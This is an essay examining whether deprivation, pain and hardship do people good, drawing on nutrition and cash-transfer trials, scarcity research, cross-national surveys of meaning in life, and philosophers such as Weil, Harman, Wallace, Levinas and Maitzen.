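The best-known evidence comes from a trial that the Institute of Nutrition of Central America and Panama ran from 1969 to 1977 in four villages in eastern Guatemala. The researchers paired the villages by size. In each pair, they chose one village at random to receive *atole*, a gruel rich in protein, and gave the other *fresco*, a sweet drink with no protein and about a third of the calories. Anyone could have their village's supplement twice a day, and all four villages got the same free medical care.

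Researchers went back between 2002 and 2004, when the children were 25 to 42 years old. *Effect of a nutrition intervention during early childhood on economic productivity in Guatemalan adults* (John Hoddinott and colleagues, 2008) covers 1,424 of the original 2,392 children. Men who could drink *atole* from birth to the age of two earned $0.67 an hour more, an increase of 46 per cent on the average wage. Wages did not rise for women, or for men who first had access to it after the age of three.

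Women did gain in education. John Maluccio and colleagues (2009) found that women who received *atole* early completed 1.2 more years of school. Both men and women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on tests of reading and nonverbal reasoning.

These effects are large for a drink, but uncertain. The true gain in men's wages could plausibly be anywhere from $0.16 to $1.17 an hour. The study covered only four villages, so a new road or a good teacher in one of them could explain part of the difference. The researchers also could not include about two-fifths of the children.

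A trial of 129 stunted toddlers in Kingston, Jamaica, had a different result. Some received extra food, and some had weekly visits from health workers who showed their mothers how to play with them to help them learn. Paul Gertler and colleagues (2014) found that, twenty years later, the children who had received visits earned 25 per cent more than those who had not. The food had no lasting effect on earnings, perhaps because it came too late for children who were already stunted, or because families shared it. The visits gave the children something that their hardship had not, and it made them more capable adults.

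The harm comes from the deprivation, and none of this evidence shows that suffering did the damage. A child who lacks protein may not feel hungry, and a pill that took away hunger would leave her just as malnourished. But the harm from deprivation still affects the case for suffering, because anyone who expects hardship to make people wise and resilient is relying on abilities that early deprivation reduces. The trials did not test whether better-fed children later learned more from their misfortunes, though better reading and reasoning would probably help.

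### Worrying about money

Adults can also lose some of their ability to think while they are poor, and this loss seems easier to reverse. *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, by Anandi Mani and colleagues (2013), argued that worrying about money takes up attention that people need for other things.

Researchers tested 464 sugar-cane farmers in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, before and after the harvest. These farmers receive most of their income at the harvest, so the same person is poor before it and fairly well off after it. On a test of completing patterns of shapes, the farmers solved an average of 4.35 problems before the harvest and 5.45 after it. To check whether they had improved through practice, the researchers tested another 100 farmers only after the harvest. Practice did not seem to explain the difference.

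In a second set of experiments, shoppers at a mall in New Jersey thought about how they would pay for a car repair and then took similar tests. Rich and poor shoppers did equally well when the repair cost $150, but the poor shoppers did worse when it cost $1,500. Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten objected that this result became much weaker when they used people's actual incomes instead of dividing everyone into rich and poor. Mani and colleagues replied that the effect was clear when they combined their experiments.

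Attempts to confirm the theory have had mixed results:

- Leandro Carvalho and colleagues (2016) tested low-income Americans shortly before or shortly after payday, choosing at random who would be tested when. They found no difference in how well people thought. A payday is a much smaller event than a harvest, however, and people know exactly when it will come.
- Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity, many of which only reminded people of scarcity or asked them to imagine it. Some of the results held up well, and others clearly failed.
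- Qiyan Ong and colleagues (2019) studied poor people in Singapore after a charity had paid off some of their debts. People did better on a mental test, and were less anxious, if the charity had cleared more of their separate debts.
- Supreet Kaur and colleagues gave some workers in India, who were making disposable plates from leaves, part of their wages early. Those workers produced 7 per cent more afterwards and made fewer careless mistakes. The effect was largest among the poorest.

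The last study is the most convincing, because the researchers randomly chose who got the money first and everyone was doing real work. Together, the studies suggest that severe money worries make people think somewhat less well, and that merely reminding people of money has no reliable effect. These findings don't show that poor people are less intelligent. In the two Indian studies, people thought more clearly once they had been paid.

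These studies covered weeks or months, so they can't rule out that farmers may become wiser over many lean seasons, even if each one impairs their thinking for a while. But if worry uses up attention, the lean months before the harvest are a poor time to reflect on what one has learned, and many farmers go through them every year.

### Pain that medicine could relieve

Untreated pain is probably a larger part of most lives than hunger, if only because everyone dies. The Lancet Commission on Palliative Care and Pain Relief, led by the health economist Felicia Knaul, published the first full estimates in *Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief* (2017). The commission counted people with "serious health-related suffering", meaning suffering from illness or injury that interferes with a person's life and requires medical help to relieve.

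By this measure, 25.5 million (45 per cent) of the 56.2 million people who died in 2015 had suffered seriously. Another 35.5 million suffered seriously but did not die that year. More than 80 per cent of all these people lived in low and middle-income countries.

Morphine is an old, cheap drug that relieves much severe pain. The commission calculated that countries distributed 298.5 tonnes of morphine and similar opioids a year, of which low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. It also found that India had about 4 per cent of what its seriously ill patients needed and China about 16 per cent, while the United States had more than thirty times what its seriously ill patients needed.

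The figures for India and China matter most because the average person is much more likely to live in a country like these than in one of the poorest. She will probably never starve, but if she gets cancer, she may well die in severe pain that a hospital in Toronto would have treated.

The American figure is not a model for other countries, because doctors there also prescribed opioids for long-term pain on a scale that led to widespread addiction and many deaths. Fear of a similar outcome is one reason other governments restrict morphine so tightly. A shortage of trained staff and poor supply also limit access. But the commission estimated that closing the gap would cost only about $145 million a year at the lowest international prices, so cost is a weak reason for not doing it.

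*The evolution of serious health-related suffering from 1990 to 2021*, a 2025 update by Knaul and colleagues, estimates that about 73 million people experienced such suffering in 2021, roughly three-quarters more than in 1990. About four-fifths of them lived in low- and middle-income countries. Much of the rise comes from larger and older populations, so it doesn't show that treatment has become worse.

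This pain fails the first two of the four questions. It no longer warns the patient of anything, since she and her doctors know about the tumour. The last weeks of life may, as some people believe, bring families together or give the dying a chance to make peace with others, but both are easier when the patient isn't in agony. Too much morphine can make her drowsy, but if she has the drug, she can decide for herself whether she prefers some pain to a clouded mind.

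### When suffering destroys the person who might learn from it

The French philosopher Simone Weil, who had severe headaches and had experienced the oppression of factory work, thought that some suffering, which she called affliction, is so bad that it differs in kind from the rest. Düringer (2023), in *Like a Fly Against a Pane of Glass*, explains that Weil put affliction at the far end of the same scale as other suffering and thought it begins at a definite point, as boiling does.

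For Weil, extreme affliction combines physical pain, distress of the soul and social degradation. It "deprives its victims of their personality and makes them into things". Düringer takes a personality to be the likes, dislikes, hopes, plans and stories about their life that a person has built up over the years. Someone in affliction loses these. She can't enjoy or plan anything, and her thoughts keep returning to the same pain without getting any further.

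If Weil is right, the idea that greater suffering brings greater growth has a serious problem. A person can learn from suffering only if it leaves enough of her intact to learn. Friends, time and luck may help her recover, but then her recovery is due to them rather than to the suffering. Düringer agrees with Brady that suffering can be an occasion for acquiring virtues, but adds that this becomes less likely as the suffering gets worse.

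Weil's account also helps explain why comfortable people may underestimate affliction. She thought that afflicted people usually can't find words for what is happening to them, and that other people can hardly bear to look at it. If she was right, survivor bias also affects writing about the lessons of suffering, since most of the writers escaped affliction or got over it.

Weil also thought that suffering has no significance and that someone who treats it as a test or a turning point is hiding from what has happened. Düringer uses this to criticize Brady, who recommends that sufferers look for positive meaning because it tends to make them happier. Düringer agrees that it does, but thinks the truth matters more.

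That seems too severe. A widow can decide to do something useful with her remaining years without believing that her husband died so that she could. Düringer herself allows real consolations, such as the company of people who love the sufferer. Weil's warning applies much better to onlookers, who have no excuse for telling a starving person that hunger has a purpose.

Weil still saw value in affliction. She called it "a marvel of divine technique", because a person who has lost her self may be open to God in a way that others are not, but she added that nobody should seek affliction for this reason. Her view depends on religious beliefs that many people don't share, and the openness she valued is almost the opposite of growth, since it doesn't make the person stronger or more capable.

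Weil's concept is also limited because it describes only what deprivation can do at its worst. She admitted that how much suffering amounts to affliction varies greatly between people, so no one can predict who will break. Viktor Frankl, for example, could still reflect on what he went through in the camps. Most poor people are not afflicted in Weil's sense. They have plans, jokes, ambitions and opinions, and it would be insulting to suggest otherwise.

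### Skills that people learn in harsh conditions

Research on skills provides the best evidence that deprivation does people some good, apart from surveys that find more meaning in life in poor countries. Psychologists used to look mainly for what was wrong with people who had hard childhoods. Willem Frankenhuis and Carolina de Weerth (2013) argued that such people might also be unusually good at what their surroundings required.

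Some studies have found that people who have faced hardship do better than others at some tasks. Seth Pollak and colleagues showed children pictures of faces that were blurred at first and gradually became clearer. Children whose parents had physically abused them recognised anger earlier than other children. Chiraag Mittal and colleagues (2015) found that adults who remembered unpredictable childhoods were better at switching their attention between tasks, at least when the researchers had first made them feel uncertain about the future. Anuj Shah and colleagues (2015) found that poorer people valued money more consistently. Richer people will often make a trip to save a sum on something cheap but not to save the same sum on something expensive, and poorer people were less likely to do this.

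These findings show that poverty does not only damage people. They are also consistent with the studies of worry about money, because someone who has to watch every rupee may become very good with prices and still have less attention left for anything else.

But the skills often come with drawbacks. The adults in Mittal's study who were better at switching attention were worse at ignoring distractions. Abused children also tend to see anger in faces that other children find ambiguous, which is sensible at home with a violent father but causes trouble with a new teacher. Later research on attention and memory has had mixed results. Most of it compares people who grew up in different conditions, so it can't show that the harsh conditions caused the differences between them.

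Even when harsh conditions did cause a skill, it may be valuable only while they last. Noticing anger early helps a child avoid a beating, but if nobody beats her, she loses very little by noticing it a second later. The skill is a good reason not to look down on her, but it is not a benefit of the abuse.

Arithmetic is a better example for someone defending hardship, because it is useful almost everywhere. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2025) studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all could work out complicated bills in their heads, quickly and correctly, but most could not solve textbook-style problems that were equally hard or easier. Children from nearby schools who had never sold anything were good at the textbook problems and bad at the market ones.

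The market children worked because their families needed the money, and they learned real arithmetic skills through years of practice with prices and impatient customers. A school could give its pupils some of that practice by having them run a stall, and the market children could also learn written arithmetic if they had time for lessons.

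## Checking reports that poorer people find more meaning

In two very large surveys, people in poor countries reported more meaning in life than people in rich ones. If their poverty is the reason, relieving it could take away something they value, which would be better evidence that hardship is useful than anything in the research on growth or skills. A child can learn arithmetic in a classroom as well as at a market stall, so she doesn't need to be poor to learn it, but a sense of meaning may be harder to replace.

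### What the surveys found

The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener published the older finding in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014). They used the 2007 Gallup World Poll of more than 140,000 people in 132 countries. One question was "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?", as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones but less likely to answer yes to the question. Rich countries also had higher suicide rates.

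This result is strange because, within a country, people who find their lives meaningful are usually more satisfied with them. Across countries, *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* reports a correlation of −0.33 between average meaning and average satisfaction.

The Global Flourishing Study is a newer survey that follows the same people over several years. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe its first results in *The Global Flourishing Study*. The 202,898 participants, from 22 countries (counting Hong Kong as one), rated from 0 to 10 how worthwhile they felt the things they did were and how far they agreed with the statement "I understand my purpose in life". Meaning was again lower in countries with a higher GDP per person. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that the overall flourishing score, which also covers happiness, health and relationships,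 was slightly lower in those countries too.

The table gives some of the average purpose scores from *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, alongside each country's World Bank income group in 2023.

| Country | Purpose (0 to 10) | Income group |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.87 | Upper-middle |
| Kenya | 8.51 | Lower-middle |
| Israel | 8.44 | High |
| Tanzania | 8.02 | Lower-middle |
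| Poland | 7.77 | High |
| United States | 6.99 | High |
| Sweden | 6.65 | High |
| Japan | 5.67 | High |

In *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, Tanzania ranked ninth for meaning, behind Israel, which is many times richer. Tanzania had the lowest GDP per person in the study, at $1,326 compared with $80,412 in the United States. If deprivation produced meaning, we would expect Tanzania to rank first.

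The study also included no low-income countries. National Geographic's *Happiness and wealth aren't enough* says that lower-income countries are "outflourishing" wealthy ones, but the evidence comes from places like Indonesia and Mexico and doesn't cover Burundi or South Sudan. The Gallup poll did include some very poor countries, such as Haiti and Yemen.

VanderWeele and colleagues are careful not to claim that economic growth lowers meaning. To conclude from these surveys that deprivation gives people meaning, someone would have to assume that:

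- people in different countries mean the same thing by their answers;
- poverty explains the difference, rather than something else that varies between countries;
- a poor person finds more meaning than a richer person in the same country;
- people would lose meaning if they became less poor.

### How people answer the questions

Survey answers are hard to compare across countries. Translators may choose a stronger or weaker word for "purpose", and people in some cultures avoid the ends of a rating scale. People also tend to give more cheerful answers to an interviewer than on a web form, so a country's average can depend on how the survey was conducted.

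These problems probably don't explain the whole difference. VanderWeele and colleagues checked whether Japan's scores were low because Japanese people prefer the middle of a scale, and found that Japan also scored low on questions with only two possible answers. Gallup's question about meaning also had only two answers, but it had a different weakness. About nine in ten people worldwide answered yes, as Samantha Heintzelman and Laura King pointed out in *Life Is Pretty Meaningful* (2014), and a yes doesn't show whether a person's sense of purpose is mild or strong.

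The wording may also favour religious people. A devout woman in Kenya may take "I understand my purpose in life" as a question about what God wants from her. A Swede who believes that nobody has a purpose in that sense may disagree with the statement, even if he values his work and his children. VanderWeele and colleagues' list of each country's relative weaknesses gives this some support. For Sweden and the United Kingdom, the list includes purpose but not the question about doing worthwhile things.

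### Religion and family ties

Oishi and Diener thought that religion explained much of the difference in meaning. An invented example shows how it could. Suppose that in every country 95 per cent of religious people and 80 per cent of other people say their lives have meaning. In a poor country where 90 per cent of people are religious, the total is

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5 per cent

and in a rich country where 40 per cent are religious, it is

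0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 80 = 86 per cent

The poor country is 7.5 points ahead, although being poor has given nobody any meaning.

On the religion website Patheos, Connor Wood reports that once Oishi and Diener allowed for how religious each country was, national wealth no longer significantly predicted meaning. Poverty can't explain some of the differences between countries. Haiti, Senegal and Yemen were about equally poor, but Haitians were less religious and reported much less meaning than people in the other two. Among rich countries, people in the United States, Kuwait and Ireland reported more meaning than people in France and Hong Kong, which are less religious.

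Oishi and Diener also tested other explanations. Poorer countries have less education, more children per family and less individualistic attitudes. All three were associated with more meaning, but none explained the difference as well as religion did.

PBS's *Residents of poor countries have greater sense of meaning in life* (2013) also credits strong family ties. This is plausible, but the study offers little support for it, because people in rich countries were more likely to say they had relatives or friends they could count on in trouble. Wood suspects the question translated badly, since most other research finds that religious people have more support.

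Religion doesn't fully explain the difference either. When Oishi and Diener analysed individual answers, people in poor countries were still more likely to report meaning than equally religious people in rich ones. Perhaps faith helps people more when their neighbours share it. Gallup describes research in which religious people rated their lives higher in countries where religion was more common, and suggests that a shared faith provides friends and a safety net.

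In the Global Flourishing Study, people who attended religious services more than once a week had an average purpose score of 8.49, compared with 7.19 for people who never attended. The gap between people with a job and people looking for one was less than half as large. These are only averages, and people with a strong sense of purpose may be more inclined to attend services.

A defender of hardship could reply that people turn to religion because their lives are hard, so deprivation gives them meaning indirectly. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* describes a similar theory, that religion's main function is to help people cope with misery. VanderWeele and colleagues found that people who attended services reported slightly more suffering and physical pain than people who did not, which would fit this explanation.

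But even if hardship leads people to religion, they can practise it without hardship, as millions of comfortable Americans and Israelis do every week. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) points out that close relationships and religion, two of the main sources of meaning, don't take much money. This explains how poor people can find life meaningful even if poverty isn't the source of that meaning.

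People could still lose something as they grow richer. If villagers need their church less once everyone has a pension, they may stop going and then miss the friends they saw there. VanderWeele and colleagues think it quite possible that the decline of religion accounts for much of why people in rich countries find less meaning. That would be a reason to support congregations, or to find something else that brings people together as often, but not to withhold pensions.

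### Richer and poorer people in the same country

A pattern among countries can be the reverse of the pattern among people within them. Suppose that in a poor country the poorer half of the population has an average meaning score of 8.2 and the richer half 8.6, while in a rich country the two halves score 6.8 and 7.2. The poor country has the higher average, 8.4 against 7.0, yet in both countries the richer half finds more meaning. Wood warns that people reading Oishi and Diener's results may wrongly assume that the pattern among countries also holds among individuals, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

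Within countries, most of the evidence goes against the idea that deprivation gives meaning. *Identifying childhood correlates of adult purpose and meaning across 22 countries* (Kim, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people with more income, wealth and education had a stronger sense of purpose. It then uses the Global Flourishing Study to compare adults who recalled different childhood conditions, combining the study's two questions about meaning and purpose into one score. The estimates below adjust for the other childhood conditions in the study.

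| Childhood | Compared with | Difference in adult meaning and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Family found it very difficult to get by | Family got by | −0.14 |
| Family lived comfortably | Family got by | +0.17 |
| Abuse | No abuse | −0.31 |
| Fair health | Good health | −0.20 |
| Excellent health | Good health | +0.48 |

The differences are small, and people may remember their childhoods as worse when they are unhappy now. The pattern was also reversed in the United States and Argentina, where adults who remembered money troubles in childhood reported more meaning. VanderWeele and colleagues take this as a sign that adversity sometimes leads to growth. They may be right, but among 22 countries, a few are likely to differ from the rest by chance.

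Current income may also matter less than these results suggest. *Socioeconomic Status and Psychological Well-Being* adjusted for age, gender, marital status, education and occupation, and found that income did not predict people's sense of purpose but their sense of where they stood in society did. So being looked down on may harm a poor person's sense of purpose more than her low income does.

Following people whose incomes change would be more informative. The Global Flourishing Study, which now includes mainland China, may eventually make this possible. But *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 62 per cent of participants took part in the second round, and 38 per cent in Indonesia, the country with the highest purpose score. The rounds were also about 14 months apart on average, and meaning tends not to change much in that time.

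### Suicide and national income

Oishi and Diener linked the higher suicide rates of rich countries to their lower sense of meaning. But Noah Smith, an economics writer who thinks a safer world is worth some loss of depth, claims without giving figures that suicide rates "tend strongly to fall as countries become richer" (*Toward a Shallower Future*, Noahpinion, 2024).

The two claims could both be true, because Oishi and Diener compared countries at one time and Smith is describing how countries change. The World Health Organization's estimates in *Suicide worldwide in 2019* (2021) don't fit a simple version of either. They allow for differences in age:

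| Income group | Suicides per 100,000 people, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 |
| Lower-middle | 10.1 |
| Upper-middle | 7.3 |
| High | 10.9 |

High-income countries have the highest rate, but only just, and the lowest rate is in the group immediately below them.

Smith's claim fits changes over time better. The Global Burden of Disease study estimated in 2025 that the world's suicide rate fell from about 15 per 100,000 people in 1990 to about 9 in 2021, while most countries became richer. In East Asia it fell by about two-thirds. But it rose in high-income North America and much of Latin America. South Korea's rate more than doubled between the early 1990s and 2010, while its economy grew quickly. These exceptions make "tend strongly" an overstatement.

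Suicide figures from poor countries are also unreliable. Many of these countries don't register deaths properly, and families may hide a suicide where neighbours consider it a sin or the police treat it as a crime. This makes it harder to know whether religious countries have fewer suicides. Gallup notes that Armenia, Georgia and Tajikistan are religious and have low suicide rates, but adds that religious countries differ from others in many ways.

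A suicide rate is a poor measure of meaning because it also depends on how easily people can get hold of lethal poisons. In Sri Lanka, the rate fell by about 70 per cent over the two decades after 1995, largely because the government banned the most poisonous pesticides.

### When people adjust to what they have

So far it has seemed safe to assume that people who report meaning have it, but their reports may not show that deprivation does them little harm. Amartya Sen noticed that deprived people can stop wanting what they can't have. This is an example of what the philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called adaptive preferences. Elster compared it to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and thought it usually happens without people noticing.

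Sen found an example in a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in Singur, near Calcutta. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows in that society were generally among the most deprived. Sen concluded that the widows had learned not to expect good health, or not to think of their own health as something to complain about.

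In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them that they were entitled to better. Their earlier contentment was real, but it did not show that the dirty water was harmless.

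This argument could let an outsider discount poor people's reports whenever they say they are content, and then nothing they say could count against the outsider's opinion of their lives. Uma Narayan, in her essay *Minds of Their Own* (2002), and Serene Khader, in her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), objected that deprived people often know exactly what they are missing.

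A woman may give her husband the best food because she depends on his goodwill, not because she thinks she deserves less. If so, she has made the best bargain she can, and an outsider who calls her deluded insults her and misunderstands her situation.

We can respect people's judgement without treating their contentment as a reason to leave them poor. One way is to believe everything they say. In the Gallup poll, people in poor countries reported more meaning but much less satisfaction with their lives than people in rich countries, so quoting only the first answer is not deferring to them. Another way is to offer people a real alternative, which they can refuse if they value their lives as they are. If they accept, nobody has overruled their judgement.

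Cash is a good alternative to offer, because people can spend it on whatever they think matters. Most people accept it. When the charity GiveDirectly began working in Homa Bay, in western Kenya, nearly half of the households it approached refused, an unusually high share. According to the charity, many suspected a trick, and some had heard rumours that the money came from devil worshippers. These are reasons to distrust the offer, and they don't show that people preferred to be poor.

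### What happens when poor people receive money

If poverty gave people meaning, they should lose some of that meaning when they become less poor. Trials of cash transfers come closest to testing this, because researchers can often choose at random who receives the money.

Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen (2022) combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, with 116,999 participants. An average of about two years after the transfers began, recipients' subjective well-being was 0.13 standard deviations higher and their mental health was 0.07 standard deviations better. The gains were small but increased with the size of the transfer, as one would expect if the money caused them.

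In one of the best-known trials, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro (2016) studied poor households in rural Kenya that received money from GiveDirectly. Recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.17 standard deviations and their happiness by 0.16, and they were less stressed and less depressed.

Later trials suggest that money helps poorer people more. Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn (2022) reported on 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000. Happiness rose about three times as much among recipients in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya as among those in richer countries. An American trial gave low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains then faded.

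Cornelius Christian, Lukas Hensel and Christopher Roth (2019) found that a government cash programme in Indonesia reduced suicides by about 18 per cent. A high average sense of purpose evidently does not protect everyone from the effects of poverty.

In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues followed up an experiment in which GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. The researchers had chosen at random which villages would receive the money first, and they collected records of more than 100,000 births across 653 villages. Among families who received the money, 48 per cent fewer babies died before their first birthday.

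Many of the deaths that the money prevented were from causes that good care at birth can avert. More women gave birth in hospital, and the benefit was greatest for families who lived near a hospital with doctors and received the money around the time of a birth. Death rates largely returned to their earlier level after the transfers ended. But anyone who thinks deprivation is worth keeping for the meaning it brings has to weigh that meaning against these babies' deaths.

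These studies mostly measured happiness, life satisfaction, stress and depression, and none had meaning in life as a main outcome. People who are more satisfied usually find their lives more meaningful too, so it seems unlikely that the studies missed a loss of meaning. It is possible, though, because happiness and meaning don't always rise and fall together. For example, parents of young children sometimes report less happiness and more meaning than other people.

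The trials are also too short to detect the loss of meaning that Oishi and Diener's results suggest. A family that receives $1,000 keeps its church, its neighbours and its beliefs. If prosperity weakens these, it probably does so over a generation or more, as the whole country changes. Researchers could at least find out what happens in the first few years by adding Gallup's question about meaning to the next large trial.

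## From accepting one's own suffering to allowing other people's

Even if some suffering caused a good and nothing milder would have worked, someone still has to judge whether the good was worth the suffering. People who have been through it seem well placed to judge, and many of them say they are glad it happened. But accepting one's own suffering is different from allowing someone else's, because the person who allows it doesn't have to endure it. It is easy to overlook this difference and conclude that other people should go through it too.

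Imagine a woman called Ruth who had cancer at thirty. The treatment was long and painful. In the hospital she met another patient, whom she later married, and after she recovered she left advertising and became a nurse. At forty-five she says she wouldn't change any of it. Even if she means this and remembers everything accurately, she may be wrong to conclude that her cancer was a good thing, or that someone else's would be.

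### Being glad afterwards

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when expecting to be glad of a choice is a good reason to make it. It often is, as when Harman works on a paper instead of going to a film because she knows she will be glad tomorrow that she did. But a fourteen-year-old could reason the same way about having a baby, since she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

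Both arguments seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if a person reasonably expects to reasonably prefer something later, and to be no worse a judge by then, she should prefer it now. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth stays the same. Harman argues that the principle about desires is false, because what it is reasonable to prefer changes when a person comes to love someone or when her own character changes. The young mother can reasonably be glad she had her child because she loves him, even if she admits that waiting would have been better. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, so she doesn't have that reason.

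Harman says the same about suffering. It can be unreasonable for a person to want a terrible experience later this year, even if it would give her lessons and traits she would then reasonably be glad to have.

In the case of the film, Harman's future gladness is useful evidence because it comes from the fact that working is the better choice. She lists several things that can spoil this evidence:

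- The gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would rest on misleading evidence.
- It would come from love for someone.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

The last two apply to Ruth. She loves her husband and can't identify with a forty-five-year-old advertising executive who is married to somebody else. Yet that woman might have been just as glad of her own life.

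Harman also examines an argument that some deaf adults make against giving babies cochlear implants, which would let them hear. These adults argue that they are reasonably glad nobody cured their own deafness and that their cases are not special, so nobody should cure deafness in babies. Harman answers that deafness has helped make these adults who they are, but has not yet done this for a baby. She also thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people dispute, but her objection doesn't depend on that view.

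Ruth would make the same mistake if she concluded that cancer is good for thirty-year-olds. A woman diagnosed this morning has no marriage or nursing career that depends on her having been ill.

*Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) discusses a similar worry about parents, who may recommend parenthood because they are glad that their own children exist. Survivors' testimony can still be useful if people ask about someone else's suffering. They could ask Ruth, for example, whether she would want her niece to have the same cancer at thirty. Ruth would still draw on everything she knows about the illness and what she gained from it, but she would no longer be defending her own past. She could say no without contradicting what she says about her own illness.

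### What love commits people to

R. Jay Wallace, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks that love can commit people to much more than this. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016) summarises his 2013 book. Wallace uses "affirm" to mean preferring that something in the past had not been otherwise. Full regret is the opposite preference, and nobody can have both about the same thing at the same time. According to Wallace, anyone who loves a person is committed to affirming that person's existence and whatever was necessary for it. He calls this the affirmation dynamic.

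On this view, Ruth is committed to affirming her cancer because her marriage depended on it. Suppose her husband was in the hospital because a lorry had hit his car and killed his brother. The marriage depended on that too, so Ruth would seem committed to affirming the brother's death.

Wallace accepts such conclusions. He argues that people whose lives centre on expensive pursuits are committed to affirming the unjust conditions that made those pursuits possible. He calls this the bourgeois predicament. He thinks people's attachments may also commit them to affirming atrocities, since without those atrocities the people they love might never have been born. He calls this a modest form of nihilism. A reviewer in the London Review of Books called his book "occasionally outrageous".

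Ruth can avoid the problem, though, by wishing that she and her husband had met at a friend's wedding. A mother can't do the same, since the same child could hardly have come from a different conception. But perhaps even she can love her daughter and deplore the circumstances without having an overall preference about the past.

Wallace may be right about what love commits people to, but he denies that it justifies anything retrospectively. The young mother's decision may have been wrong even though she cannot regret it. A man whose grandparents met as refugees may be unable to regret the war that drove them from their homes, but nobody would say his existence was a reason to start it.

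*The View From Here* (2014), a review of Wallace's book, mentions someone who commits a serious crime and later calls prison the best thing that ever happened to him. He may be right about prison, but if the crime had a victim, his gladness doesn't help her, and she would have good reason to be angry if he told her it had all been for the best.

### Justifying a neighbour's pain

The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas lost most of his close family in Lithuania to the Nazis. In *Useless Suffering*, he argues that after Auschwitz nobody can honestly fit other people's suffering into a plan that makes it worthwhile. He writes that "the justification of the neighbor's pain is certainly the source of all immorality". He has in mind both religious justifications, in which suffering punishes sin or leads to a reward, and the secular faith that history leads painfully to something better.

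Levinas thinks suffering has a meaning immediately when someone suffers out of compassion for another person. But he thinks this meaning is private, and that people pervert it when they preach it or offer it as an example. If he is right, Ruth may find a meaning in her illness, but she shouldn't go round the wards telling other patients about it.

Taken literally, his claim about immorality is too strong. A thief may never think about his victim's pain, let alone justify it. And a father who holds his crying son still for an injection is right to think the pain is justified. But he doesn't value the pain. He would choose a painless vaccine if he could, and the injection is for the boy's own good.

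Levinas's criticism applies much better to people who need the pain to have a purpose. He thinks explanations of suffering appeal to people because they bring peace of mind. The person they comfort is often not the person in pain, and may then feel less urgency about relieving that pain.

### If suffering always helped

The philosopher Stephen Maitzen has turned a related worry into an argument. Maitzen (2009), in *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism*, reasons in steps that come to this:

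1. If God exists, God allows people to suffer undeservedly and against their will only when the suffering brings them a net benefit.
2. So if God exists, all such suffering benefits the sufferer.
3. If it always benefits the sufferer, people have no duty to prevent it.
4. But people sometimes do have a duty to prevent it.
5. So God does not exist.

Several philosophers, religious and non-religious, accept the first step. Maitzen defends it with Kant's principle that it is wrong to use a person merely as a means, which he thinks applies even to God. The benefit also has to depend on the suffering. If one man breaks another's arm and then pays him, the money may compensate the victim, but it doesn't justify breaking his arm.

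For the third step, Maitzen imagines a painful vaccine that is certain to do everyone more good than harm, where no gentler vaccine would work. Nobody would have a duty to stop people from receiving it. For the fourth, he uses a real crime from 1983, when Charles Rothenberg, who had lost a custody dispute, poured kerosene over his sleeping six-year-old son David and set him on fire. David survived with burns over 90 per cent of his body. Anyone who could have prevented this easily and without risk ought to have done so.

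Maitzen adds that the beliefs in the first two steps together have a perverse result. God might allow a mild headache for no reason, but surely would not allow a child to burn unless the child gained by it. So the worse the agony, the more confident a believer should be that it is for the best, and the less reason there is to stop it.

The third step is also a problem for people who don't believe in God. Someone who thought suffering made everyone stronger, without exception, would have no reason to call an ambulance for an injured person's sake. People who say suffering makes us stronger do call ambulances, so presumably they think there are exceptions.

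### How theists reply

Some theists reject the first step. Jeff Jordan, whose work Maitzen builds on, advises this because he too thinks the principle corrupts morality. Rejecting it preserves the duty to help, but believers then have to accept that God lets some people suffer without any benefit to them, perhaps for the sake of others. Critics objected to Hick's appeal to mystery for the same reason.

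Eleonore Stump keeps the principle. She argues that only God can see how much suffering will do a particular person good, so it is reasonable for people to relieve as much of it as they can. She adds that trying to help is good for their characters. Maitzen replies that this makes helping reasonable but not a duty. He also objects that someone who deprived a sufferer of a real benefit to improve his own character would have the wrong priorities.

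Believers could say that people have to help because God commands it. Maitzen and Jordan think this answer replaces compassion with obedience. The command would also be strange if suffering always did the sufferer good.

*Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?* (2011) disputes the third step. It argues that people can have a duty to prevent an act even if the act benefits the person it is done to. This seems right about wrongdoing. A policeman should stop a mugging, even if the victim would have moved to a safer town and been happier there. It is less clear how far the argument extends to a child with an infection, since an infection is not a wrongful act.

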